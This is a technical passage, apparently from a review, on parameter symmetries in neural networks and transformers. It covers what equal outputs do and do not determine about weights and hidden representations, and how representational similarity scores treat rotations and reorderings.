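A training run's starting weights partly determine which of the equivalent Qs and Ks it ends with, just as they partly determine the scale of a ReLU neuron. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) illustrates this with a product UVᵀ of two 2-by-2 matrices. Three combinations of the matrices' entries stay constant under gradient flow, including the sum of the squares in U's first column minus the same sum for V. The symmetry has four dimensions, but the fourth, a rotation, does not produce another constant.

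### Rotary position encoding

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need a way to encode positions. The original method adds a fixed vector for each position to the input, which doesn't change the symmetries. Most recent language models instead use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes xQRKᵀyᵀ, where the rotation R depends only on how far apart the two tokens are.

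Now R stands between A and A⁻¹, and they cancel at every distance only if A commutes with R. In the example above, A does not commute with R, so the scores can differ. If the distance between the tokens rotates the key by 90 degrees, the original key (1, 2) becomes (−2, 1), and its score with the query (3, 5) is −1. After the change of coordinates, the key (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1), and its score with the query (8, 5) is −3. Tran and colleagues prove that the only changes to queries and keys that preserve the scores at every distance are a rotation and a stretch within each pair of coordinates, with the key stretched by the inverse factor.

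A free choice of a 64-by-64 invertible matrix has 64² = 4,096 dimensions. A rotation and a stretch have two, and a head of size 64 has 32 pairs:

| Free dimensions in a head of size 64 | Without rotary encoding | With rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 4,096 | 64 |
| Values and outputs | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Total | 8,192 | 4,160 |

If the residual stream has 512 dimensions, the head has 131,072 weights. About 6% of the dimensions of its weight space are redundant without rotary encoding, and about 3% with it. Tran and colleagues note that rotary attention can therefore compute a larger family of functions with the same number of weights. They also use the symmetries to align transformers before merging them.

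Rotary encoding also allows finer matching, because each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed and no symmetry can exchange or mix pairs. If two rotary layers are equivalent, the tenth pair of query coordinates in one head corresponds to the tenth pair in the matching head, although a rotation can still mix the two coordinates within a pair. The value coordinates have no such pair structure, so they can't be matched this way.

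### Recovering a layer by asking it questions

Researchers can also recover an attention layer from its answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, study a layer with H heads that returns a single number, computed at the last token. The questioner chooses the input vectors freely and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit a token q by itself, then a slightly altered copy of q followed by m unaltered copies.
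2. In each head, the altered token receives the weight r/(m + r), where r is the exponential of the change in its score. Subtracting the answer for q alone leaves the sum of cr/(m + r) over the heads, where c is the change in the altered token's value.
3. As a function of m, this sum blows up at m = −r, once for each head. The answers for m = 1 to 2H are enough to work out every r and c, much as the blow-ups of tanh reveal the neurons of a tanh network.
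4. Repeat with other tokens and other alterations, and also with sums of them. Only numbers from the same head add up consistently, which shows which results belong together.
5. Solve linear equations for each head's query-key product and for its value-output product, here a single vector.

The procedure needs 4Hd² − 2H + 1 questions, or about 8.4 million for eight heads (H) and 512 dimensions (d). It recovers the products but not the separate matrices, because the outputs do not determine them. It merges heads that have the same query-key product into one. An earlier method by Bhattamishra and colleagues handled a single head, or several heads if they occupied separate subspaces that the questioner already knew.

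Kim and Kim's guarantee assumes exact answers. Under some conditions, small errors in the answers cause proportional errors in the recovered weights, but the constant of proportionality depends on the layer and can be arbitrarily large. They also extend the method to a transformer with one attention layer and one ReLU layer without biases.

Which changes inside a deep transformer leave its outputs the same is an open question. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) lists identifiability proofs for many feedforward networks, but for attention networks it cites only some results on a linear variant. Theorems about a single layer don't answer the question for deep networks, because they assume that the layer's outputs are known, whereas a deep network's behaviour reveals only its final outputs.

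A later layer may also discard what a head produces. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters to check brackets and count how deeply they nest. Removing either of two heads in the second layer raised the loss by less than 0.0001, although their value-output matrices were about as large as those of heads that mattered. Outputs barely constrain the weights of such heads, which differed from run to run.

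### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream adds a symmetry that spans the whole network. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Multiplying every writing matrix by a rotation and every reading matrix by the inverse of that rotation rotates the stream but leaves the outputs unchanged. The rotation must be the same at every depth because each layer adds to what earlier layers wrote.

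Without normalisation, the weights could be adjusted to compensate for any invertible change of basis in the residual stream. But transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it, commonly with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so applying them before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. This is generally not true of stretches. Many versions of RMSNorm then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which can be merged into the next weight matrix before the stream is rotated. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. For a stream with 512 dimensions, the rotations alone form a family with 512 · 511/2 = 130,816 dimensions.

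Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this by applying random rotations to all the matrices of a language model with 200 million parameters. The loss changed far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. Individual coordinates of the residual stream therefore need not mean anything, unlike the neurons of the feedforward layers, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

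### Training with Adam favours some coordinates

Trained transformers nevertheless treat some coordinates of the residual stream differently. Tim Dettmers had found coordinates with values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their own model had such extreme values. If the model stored its features in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector would look like draws from a bell curve. Kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, is 3 for a bell curve. It was far higher in the trained model, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

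LayerNorm did not cause the outliers, because they remained when RMSNorm replaced it. Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and the outliers appeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute, but not in the residual stream. This left the Adam optimizer as the main suspected cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not consider this proven. Adam adjusts each weight's step according to the past size of that weight's gradient, so its updates depend on the coordinates.

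Caples and Neuhaus tested the suspicion in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose updates rotate along with the weights. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

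Adam's dependence on coordinates also affects what a network learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two copies in each pair started as the same function and saw the same data in the same order, differing only by a random rotation of the queries and keys inside each head. Under SGD they stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end their query-key products differed by 56%. A change of coordinates inside a head doesn't change its query-key product, so the two copies now differed by more than a rotation inside each head.

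The architecture is still symmetric. Rotating a finished model can hide its outliers without changing any output, so the favoured coordinates can be identified from activations but not from behaviour. A favoured basis could make matching easier. But Adam treats the coordinates alike under reordering and sign flips, as Singh points out, so the argument about neuron order applies here too, and an outlier in coordinate 7 of one run may appear in coordinate 300 of the next.

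### One dictionary, nine training runs

McCann used sparse autoencoders to test how the residual streams of separately trained models relate. A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns a layer's activation vector into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder assigns each feature a direction and rebuilds the vector as a sum of those directions, weighted by the feature strengths. Explained variance measures how closely the rebuilt vectors match the originals. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

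The models were nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and a 512-dimensional stream. McCann trained dictionaries on the first run and applied them to the others at seven points along the stream. Mean explained variance ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11 and was negative from the output of the third layer onward. McCann then used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that best mapped another run's activations onto those of the first run on the same text. After this rotation, the same dictionaries had explained variance between 0.85 and 0.99. The result was similar for the bracket model, with scores of about 0.98 to 0.99 after rotation.

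The streams of these runs differ, and a rotation removes most of the difference that matters to the dictionary. However, a dictionary can score well even if the features don't match. On the bracket model, McCann also gave the dictionaries random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the dictionaries rebuilt them with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation may therefore produce a good score just by lining up the directions in which the activations vary most. Checking whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both runs is a more direct comparison. On Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's strengths in two runs was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it.

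The fits also don't show that the runs are rotated copies of one network. For each pair of runs, McCann fitted a separate rotation at each of the seven points, whereas the architecture's symmetry requires the same rotation throughout the stream.

### Is the rotation random?

McCann makes a stronger claim, that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences between two matrices' entries. A random rotation in 512 dimensions is about √(2 · 512) = 32 from the identity, and the fitted rotations averaged 31.99. Their eigenvalues, which give the angles of rotation, were also spread around the circle as evenly as those of random rotations. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the work, McCann asks readers to examine this claim most closely.

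Random rotations would be expected after training with SGD. If the starting weights favour no direction and the updates rotate along with the weights, every rotation of the final network is equally likely, just as every order of the neurons is. With Adam, this is guaranteed only for reorderings and sign flips, so the claim that rotations are random needs evidence.

Activations don't vary equally across all 512 dimensions. Errors in a direction with little variance barely affect the fit, so noise determines the fitted rotation there. If most directions have little variance, the fitted matrix will look random regardless of how it acts on the few that carry the information.

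McCann describes the activations at the first measuring point in Pythia as "extremely low-rank", meaning that they occupy few dimensions. Data there can't determine most of the rotation, yet the rotation passed the same test of randomness as the rotations at all the other points.

The other sign comes from the bracket model. McCann compared two moments late in a single training run, between which the activations hardly changed. A dictionary from the earlier moment still scored at least 0.90 at the later one without any rotation. Yet the fitted rotation at the input lay 10.4 from the identity, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation in 64 dimensions. The inputs consist of nine meaningful tokens and six position coordinates, so they span at most 15 dimensions. A rotation that left those 15 dimensions unchanged and was random in the other 49, which the inputs do not use, would still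 lie √98, or about 9.9, from the identity.

The eigenvalue test assumes independent values, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another and so are spaced more evenly than independent draws. If the rotations were random, a calibrated test would give p-values spread between 0 and 1, but all 56 comparisons gave a p-value of about 1. A random reordering of the coordinates would also pass this test. McCann checks for reorderings separately and finds that the nearest one is 29.6 away from the fitted rotation, about as far as for a random matrix. That counts against a general pairing of coordinates between runs, but a few shared outliers would barely change the distance. Ten perfectly paired coordinates would lower it only to about 29.3.

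The unrotated dictionary's severe failure is evidence that orientation differs greatly between runs, but it does not prove that the orientations are uniformly random. Repeating the tests on only the directions that carry most of the variance would be more informative.

### Directions that match too well

Before any rotation, McCann also trained a dictionary on each run and compared the decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the intermediate layers of Pythia, at least 99% of features had a match in the other run with a similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity of the best matches was 0.91 to 0.93.

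These numbers are hard to reconcile with a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, and even the best match among the 4,096 directions in one of these dictionaries would rarely exceed 0.2. A decoder also has to rebuild the activations of its own run, so if those activations are a rotated version of another run's, the decoder's directions should be rotated too. This is a problem for McCann's explanation that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

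One possible explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same random weights and training moved many of their directions very little. Those features would match regardless of what the models had learned. Repeating the comparison with a different random start for each dictionary would settle this. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two large dictionaries for the same model had only 30% of features in common, which gives some reason for suspicion. However, EleutherAI cites earlier work in which dictionaries of McCann's type were quite stable.

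### Aligned activations, different weights

McCann also tried to match weights directly, using four more runs of the bracket model that shared the first run's input and output matrices and produced almost the same outputs. The search for a match could reorder heads and neurons, rescale neurons, and rotate both the heads' internal coordinates and the residual stream. Even at the best alignment, the worst-matching matrix had a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30, against a target of 0.001 set in advance.

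Part of that gap may come from the search, which allowed only rotations inside the heads although every invertible matrix is a symmetry there. The search could therefore find a difference between heads that compute the same thing. But the largest differences were in the second feedforward layer, where this restriction doesn't apply. Corresponding components also differed in importance between runs. When McCann disabled ten components one at a time, the damage in the first run correlated with the damage in the aligned runs at only 0.52 to 0.69.

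## Does the same behaviour force similar hidden representations?

Networks with the same behaviour can arrange the same inputs very differently in their middle layers, although behaviour constrains the last layer much more. Researchers often compare networks by how their hidden layers arrange a set of inputs, without looking at the weights, and take a similar arrangement as a sign that two networks work in a similar way.

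### Measuring an arrangement

Suppose a network receives P inputs, and the hidden activations for each input form one column of a matrix H. The representational similarity matrix, or RSM, is HᵀH. Its entry for inputs i and j is the dot product hᵢ·hⱼ, which is large when both inputs strongly activate the same neurons. Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole layer leaves the RSM unchanged, because (QH)ᵀ(QH) = HᵀH for any orthogonal matrix Q. Rescaling a single neuron changes the RSM. Researchers commonly compare two RSMs by correlating their off-diagonal entries, which cover all pairs of different inputs.

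Starting from the earlier linear network, whose weight matrices are both the identity, we can change either the RSM or the function without changing the other. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a hidden similarity of 0. After the change of coordinates G, which adds the second hidden coordinate to the first, their hidden vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a similarity of 1, but the outputs stay the same. Conversely, changing only the second weight matrix changes the function but not the RSM.

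Braun and colleagues worked out how far this freedom extends among all two-layer linear networks that fit their training data as well as possible. The hidden layer must carry the information the task requires, but it can also carry irrelevant information if the output weights cancel it. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy, they found an optimal solution whose hidden activations, when plotted, formed the outline of an elephant. That network's RSM had plenty of structure, but none of it reflected the hierarchy.

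The freedom disappears if the network must also have the smallest possible weights, measured by the sum of their squares. The training data then determine the hidden activations up to a rotation or reflection, and so determine the RSM completely. In the hierarchy task, this RSM reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs selects these small-weight solutions, because both depend only on the function the network computes. Robustness to noise in the weights also depends on how the network computes that function, because an error in the output weights is multiplied by the hidden activations and an error in the input weights is multiplied by the output weights. Braun and colleagues proved that the networks most robust to weight noise all have the same RSM.

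Researchers also changed the hidden representations of a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits with 1,024 hidden neurons. They adjusted the trained network until its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before, but its exact outputs changed. Other changes, such as adding neurons that don't affect the output, preserved the function exactly and still removed the task's structure from the representational similarity matrix (RSM).

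### Six small networks that compute exclusive-or

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues extended the analysis to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Their first example is exclusive-or (XOR), the task of deciding whether two inputs, each −1 or 1, have different signs. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons from different random starts. The 296 networks that reached a near-zero loss fell into six types.

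The six types form two families. Three depend only on the difference between the inputs, t = x₂ − x₁, and the other three only on the sum, s = x₁ + x₂. One network from each family, rescaled to give whole numbers, is

- difference: 2 ReLU(t) − ReLU(t + 2) + 1
- sum: ReLU(s + 2) − 2 ReLU(s) − 1

Both give 1 when the signs differ and −1 when they agree, so their outputs on the four possible inputs are identical. Their hidden similarities are not:

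| Pair of inputs | Difference network | Sum network |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.03. It can be even lower for networks in the same family. Replacing t with −t in the difference network gives another of the six types, and its similarities correlate with those of the original at −0.66. The two most common types, |t| − 1 and 1 − |s|, account for 171 of the 296 successful runs. In both, every pair of different inputs has a similarity of 0, so the correlation is undefined.

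These networks agree on the four inputs but compute different functions elsewhere, which could explain their different geometries. In their main results, Theiss and colleagues rule out this explanation by holding the function fixed on every possible input.

### One function, opposite geometries

Theiss and colleagues consider the symmetries of networks with one hidden layer, including those that involve redundant neurons. These symmetries change the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing those operations. A feature here is one neuron's list of activations across the inputs.

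The RSM is a sum with one term per neuron, HᵀH = Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ, where vⱼ is the feature of neuron j. Duplicating a neuron doubles its term, and multiplying its incoming weights by α multiplies the term by α². The sum consists of an essential part, which comes from neurons on creases where the function bends, and an auxiliary part, which comes from all the others, such as unread neurons and groups that cancel out.

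Adding the neurons ReLU(2 − 2x₂) and ReLU(2 − 2x₁) to the one-neuron network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) does not change its function if both have outgoing weight 0. On the inputs A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1), the first added neuron has activations 2, 2 and 0, and the second has activations 2, 0 and 2.

| Pair | Original similarity | With two unread neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 4 |
| A and C | 0 | 4 |
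| B and C | 1 | 1 |

B and C were the most similar pair and are now the least similar. The correlation between the two columns is −1, although both networks compute the same function.

The same construction works for larger sets of inputs if they are affinely independent, meaning that some choice of a neuron's weights and bias gives any list of pre-ReLU values on them. For any pair of inputs, a neuron can therefore be active on those two and output zero on the rest. Adding such a neuron, unread, raises the similarity of that pair by any chosen amount. With one for each pair, the off-diagonal similarities can follow any pattern, up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect correlation. If the original features interfere with the pattern, they can be scaled down.

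Theiss and colleagues prove that, for any function such a network can compute and any reference RSM, there are networks computing that function whose RSMs have a correlation with the reference arbitrarily close to 1, and others with a correlation arbitrarily close to −1. The reference could come from another network or from a brain recording, as long as its off-diagonal entries aren't all equal.

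For P inputs, the construction needs up to P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the minimum that can compute the function. This maximum is 2 for three inputs and 4,949 for a hundred. With fewer extra neurons, the range of possible correlations is smaller, but it grows with network width until it reaches its limit. Imitating a particular network can take far fewer extra neurons. Adding copies of that network's neurons, without connecting them to the output, and amplifying them brings the correlation close to 1, even if the two networks compute unrelated functions.

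Affine independence also limits the number of test inputs. For a network that takes 784 pixel values, at most 785 images can be affinely independent. With more images, the network may be unable to produce some similarity patterns. Theiss and colleagues give the example of a ReLU network with a single input, tested at −1, 0 and 1. Suppose that in the reference, −1 and 1 are similar to each other but not to 0. A neuron that is active at both −1 and 1 must also be active at 0, because its input is a straight-line function of the network's input. So no such network can have a positive correlation with this reference.

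Neurons in two networks can still have counterparts when the networks' RSMs disagree completely. However much these symmetries change the RSM, there is still at least one neuron, possibly reflected, for every crease where the function bends. In the example above, both networks contain ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

### Choosing the smallest weights

As in linear networks, a preference for small weights can restore a unique geometry. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias form a vector of length p, and its outgoing weights form a vector of length q. The function fixes the product pq, which determines how sharply the neuron bends it. The neuron's weight penalty, p² + q², is then smallest when p = q. Neurons with zero outgoing weights and groups of neurons whose outputs cancel only add to the penalty, so the network with the smallest penalty has none. Each remaining neuron then contributes to the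 RSM in proportion to how sharply it bends the function.

Theiss and colleagues prove that all the cheapest networks for a function have the same RSM, whatever their width, under two conditions:

- Neurons on the function's own creases must be able to produce the whole function without opposing one another at any crease, and the network must be wide enough to hold them. The function 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) fails this condition. Its slope rises by 1 at zero, but the first neuron there contributes a rise of 2 and the second a fall of 1.
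- For each crease, multiply the incoming weights and bias by the outgoing weights. The resulting vectors or matrices must be linearly independent. This excludes reflections that would leave the function unchanged at no extra cost.

The result covers networks with no output bias or a fixed one. This restriction matters because the earlier example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and its mirrored version, 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x), compute the same function and have the same weight penalty, apart from the output bias. If that bias can vary freely, a preference for small weights does not favour either network, yet their RSMs differ.

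A related rule penalises the hidden activations instead of the incoming weights. It often gives a unique RSM too, but sometimes no network minimises the total penalty. For example, if the test inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(x − 2) outputs zero on all of them. Its incoming weight and bias can grow without adding to the penalty while its outgoing weight shrinks towards zero, so the total penalty keeps falling without reaching a minimum.

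### Which solutions does training reach?

These theorems show that very different geometries exist for one function, and that certain rules would select one of them, but they don't describe what training does. Many of the constructed networks look contrived because they contain large unread neurons that ordinary training might never produce. Weight decay, a common training method that steadily shrinks the weights, would tend to remove such neurons.

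Training may also not reach the smallest weights. In the network with the smallest weights, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced, but in the idealised training that Nurisso and colleagues analysed, a neuron that starts out unbalanced stays unbalanced. Starting from very small weights keeps the imbalance small, and Braun and colleagues' digit classifier did develop a task-related RSM from such a start. But the person training the network chooses how large the starting weights are, and we can't infer that choice from the network's behaviour.

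Even if small weights always selected the same implementation of a given function, that would not explain the XOR results. All six types of network meet the conditions for a unique smallest-weight RSM, but each type computes a different function and so has its own RSM. Ordinary training produced all six types. Small weights would also need to select the same function in every run.

Networks with the same behaviour may also differ internally more than the theorems describe. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their symmetries generate every network that computes a given function, and they consider only networks with one hidden layer. In a deep network, a middle layer can also vary in ways that later layers remove before they affect the output.

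### What equal outputs determine in the last layer

No later hidden layer can hide differences in the last one. A language model turns its final representation of a text x, a vector h(x) with M coordinates, into probabilities for the next token. It has a vector g(y) for each possible token y, and

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Many image classifiers have the same form, with class labels in place of tokens.

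Suppose a second model, with vectors h′ and g′ of the same size, gives exactly the same probabilities for every x and y. Pick one token y₀ and compare every other token with it. The denominator cancels, which leaves

h(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = h′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Now choose M tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Put these differences in the rows of a matrix L, and those of the second model in L′. Then Lh(x) = L′h′(x) for every x, and since L is invertible,

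h(x) = L⁻¹L′h′(x).

The two representations therefore differ only by a linear map. If the vectors h(x) span all M dimensions, the map must also be invertible. Roeder and colleagues proved a similar result in 2021. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a version for a final layer with biases. A bias can cancel a constant shift, so the representations may then differ by an affine map (a linear map plus a shift).

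The models may have different architectures and training histories, as long as their final representations have the same number of dimensions. Any linear function of the first model's final layer is also a linear function of the second's. But the map between the two layers can be any member of GL(M), so behaviour still doesn't match individual coordinates. It doesn't determine the RSM either, because a map that stretches or shears the space changes the dot products.

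The diversity condition requires, among other things, that the token differences span all M dimensions. GPT-2, an early language model, easily meets this requirement because it has about 50,000 tokens and a representation with roughly a thousand dimensions. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer fails it, because ten classes give only nine independent differences. The classifier's outputs therefore depend on at most nine of the 512 dimensions and give no information about the other 503.

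*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers whose labels depend on latent variables, the underlying quantities that generate the data. If the final layer has enough dimensions, the part of an optimal representation that affects the output is a linear function of the latent variables, and the rest is unconstrained. If the layer has too few dimensions, the optimal representation is generally nonlinear, and this guarantee no longer holds.

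Zhou and Klindt also give conditions under which single neurons would match across networks. They assume that the latent variables are non-negative and sparsely distributed, that the layer has exactly one neuron per latent variable, that activations cannot be negative, and that the network has the smallest activations of any optimal solution. Each neuron then encodes one latent variable, so two networks that both reached this optimum would have the same neurons up to order and scale. In simulations with ten random starts, networks approached this arrangement only when the data were sparse and the activations non-negative. Otherwise, the neurons still responded to mixtures of latent variables.

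### When outputs are only nearly equal

Two separately trained models almost never give the same probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each label, it takes the log of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, then averages these logs using the first model's probabilities as weights. Differences on labels to which both models give very low probability therefore add little to the divergence.

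Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that even an extremely small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not guarantee similar representations. Their construction can be illustrated with four labels in two dimensions. In the first model, the vectors for labels A, B, C and D have length 10 and point north, east, south and west. Each input's representation has length 1 and points in the direction of its correct label. The second model is the same except that B and C swap places.

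Both models give the correct label a probability of about 0.9999, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. However, inputs labelled A and C have opposite representations in the first model and perpendicular ones in the second. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map relates the two representations. Increasing the length of the label vectors from 10 to 20 reduces the divergence to about 0.00000004 and leaves the representations unchanged.

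Two classifiers can therefore both have almost perfect loss and still organise their classes differently. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that some performed about equally well but had very different representations, apparently for a similar reason.

In the four-label example, the two models disagree about the improbable labels. For an input labelled A, the second model assigns C about 22,000 times the probability that the first does, but both probabilities are tiny. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance, based on the variance of log-probabilities, that takes such differences into account. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, a measure of how far their representations are from being linearly related is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions, so the guarantee weakens as M grows.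 In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and also had more similar representations.

Lee and Kondor's approximate theorem is compatible with the KL result. Under the theorem, nearly equal outputs force nearly aligned representations, but Lee and Kondor compare the scores before the model turns them into probabilities, and in the four-label example those scores differ by as much as 10. Their bound also depends on the output weights. If these weights make the scores barely depend on some direction of the representation, two representations can differ greatly in that direction while their scores differ only slightly.

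The four-label construction relies on nearly certain predictions. Language models often spread their probability over many plausible next tokens, so a small KL divergence may constrain them more tightly than it constrains a confident image classifier.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Many researchers expect capable models to become alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They argue partly from task difficulty. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so models that do more should have less room to differ. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle.

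Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also found that better language models were more similar to vision models. To measure this, they took matching pictures and captions, identified each item's nearest neighbours in both models, and calculated the share of neighbours the models had in common. The share rose with language ability but reached only 0.16, where 1 means complete agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

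Theiss and colleagues object that a difficult task restricts the function a network computes, but a large network can implement the same function in many ways. In practice, developers build larger networks for harder tasks, so the space of implementations need not shrink even if fewer functions solve the task. Their theorem about RSMs supports the objection, because in a wide enough network the possible correlations with a reference have the same limits for every function, however complicated.

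The objection shows that difficulty alone can't fully explain convergence, but it doesn't show that trained networks fail to converge. Huh and colleagues accept that models can fit the same training data with different internal representations. They add the hypothesis that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger models. Theiss and colleagues consider this kind of extra constraint necessary. The remaining disagreement is about whether real training favours simple solutions strongly enough to produce convergence, which the theorems can't settle.

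Braun and colleagues suggest robustness to noise in the weights as one candidate for such a preference. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proposes that convergence depends mainly on whether the tasks together cover all the underlying variables in the data. It also suggests that limits on energy could help convergence by removing activity that the tasks don't need, though Huh and colleagues had expected such limits to make specialised models diverge.

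The argument from difficulty is strongest for the last layer, where each additional label can add an independent equation that the representation must satisfy, until the equations cover all its dimensions. A model that predicts 50,000 tokens has much less freedom in its last layer than one that chooses among ten classes. Middle layers aren't directly connected to the outputs in this way.

The evidence for convergence has also weakened since 2024. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise the score expected by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They corrected for both effects by randomly shuffling which inputs corresponded and measuring the scores that remained. After the correction,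 most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Different models still tended to have the same inputs as close neighbours, but not the same distances between those neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports convergence in larger-scale relations between inputs, and disputes the idea that only local neighbourhoods converge. It also finds that convergence weakens as the comparison requires closer agreement on distances. Both studies therefore give more support to shared relations between inputs than to shared distances. Even perfect agreement on distances would not determine which neurons correspond, because rotating a layer's activations changes what each neuron responds to without changing the distance between any two inputs.

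## Do similarity scores compare neurons or the spaces they span?

Some similarity scores compare individual neurons, while others compare only the space that a layer's neurons span together. The same two layers can therefore score perfectly on one and poorly to moderately on another. Every score ignores some set of transformations, such as reorderings or rotations, and two layers count as identical if one of these turns the first layer's activations into the second's. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) describes this dependence on the choice of transformations in terms of an observer. Representations that look distinct to an observer limited to simple maps may be identical to one who can use more flexible maps.

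### How the scores work

Researchers compare two layers by running both networks on the same n inputs and recording the layers' activations. The matrices X and Y hold these activations, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's mean subtracted.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller layer has no dimensions left. Researchers often average these correlations into a single score. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the result, because the weights can undo it.

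Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the index that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. The same number results from multiplying the two networks' RSMs entry by entry and adding up the products, so CKA in effect compares RSMs. It does not change if either layer is rotated, reflected or scaled as a whole.

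Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. It too disregards rotations and reflections, and researchers usually scale both matrices to length 1 first so that overall size doesn't count. One-to-one matching distance has the same formula, but Q must be a permutation matrix, so it disregards only the order of the neurons.

One-to-one matching needs layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction. Their method chooses a table of weights Pᵢⱼ, none of them negative, that minimises

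Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the activations of single neurons across the inputs. Each neuron in a layer of N has a total weight of 1/N to distribute, and can divide it among several partners. If the layers have equal widths, the best solution is an ordinary one-to-one pairing. A related score uses the same kind of table to maximise the average correlation between partners.

All these scores require recorded activations, and behaviour doesn't determine their values. For example, Theiss and colleagues' networks computed the same function with opposite representational similarity matrices (RSMs).

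### A rotation by 45 degrees

Suppose that network A has two neurons, and that on four inputs their activations are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network B's neurons are A's rotated by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2.

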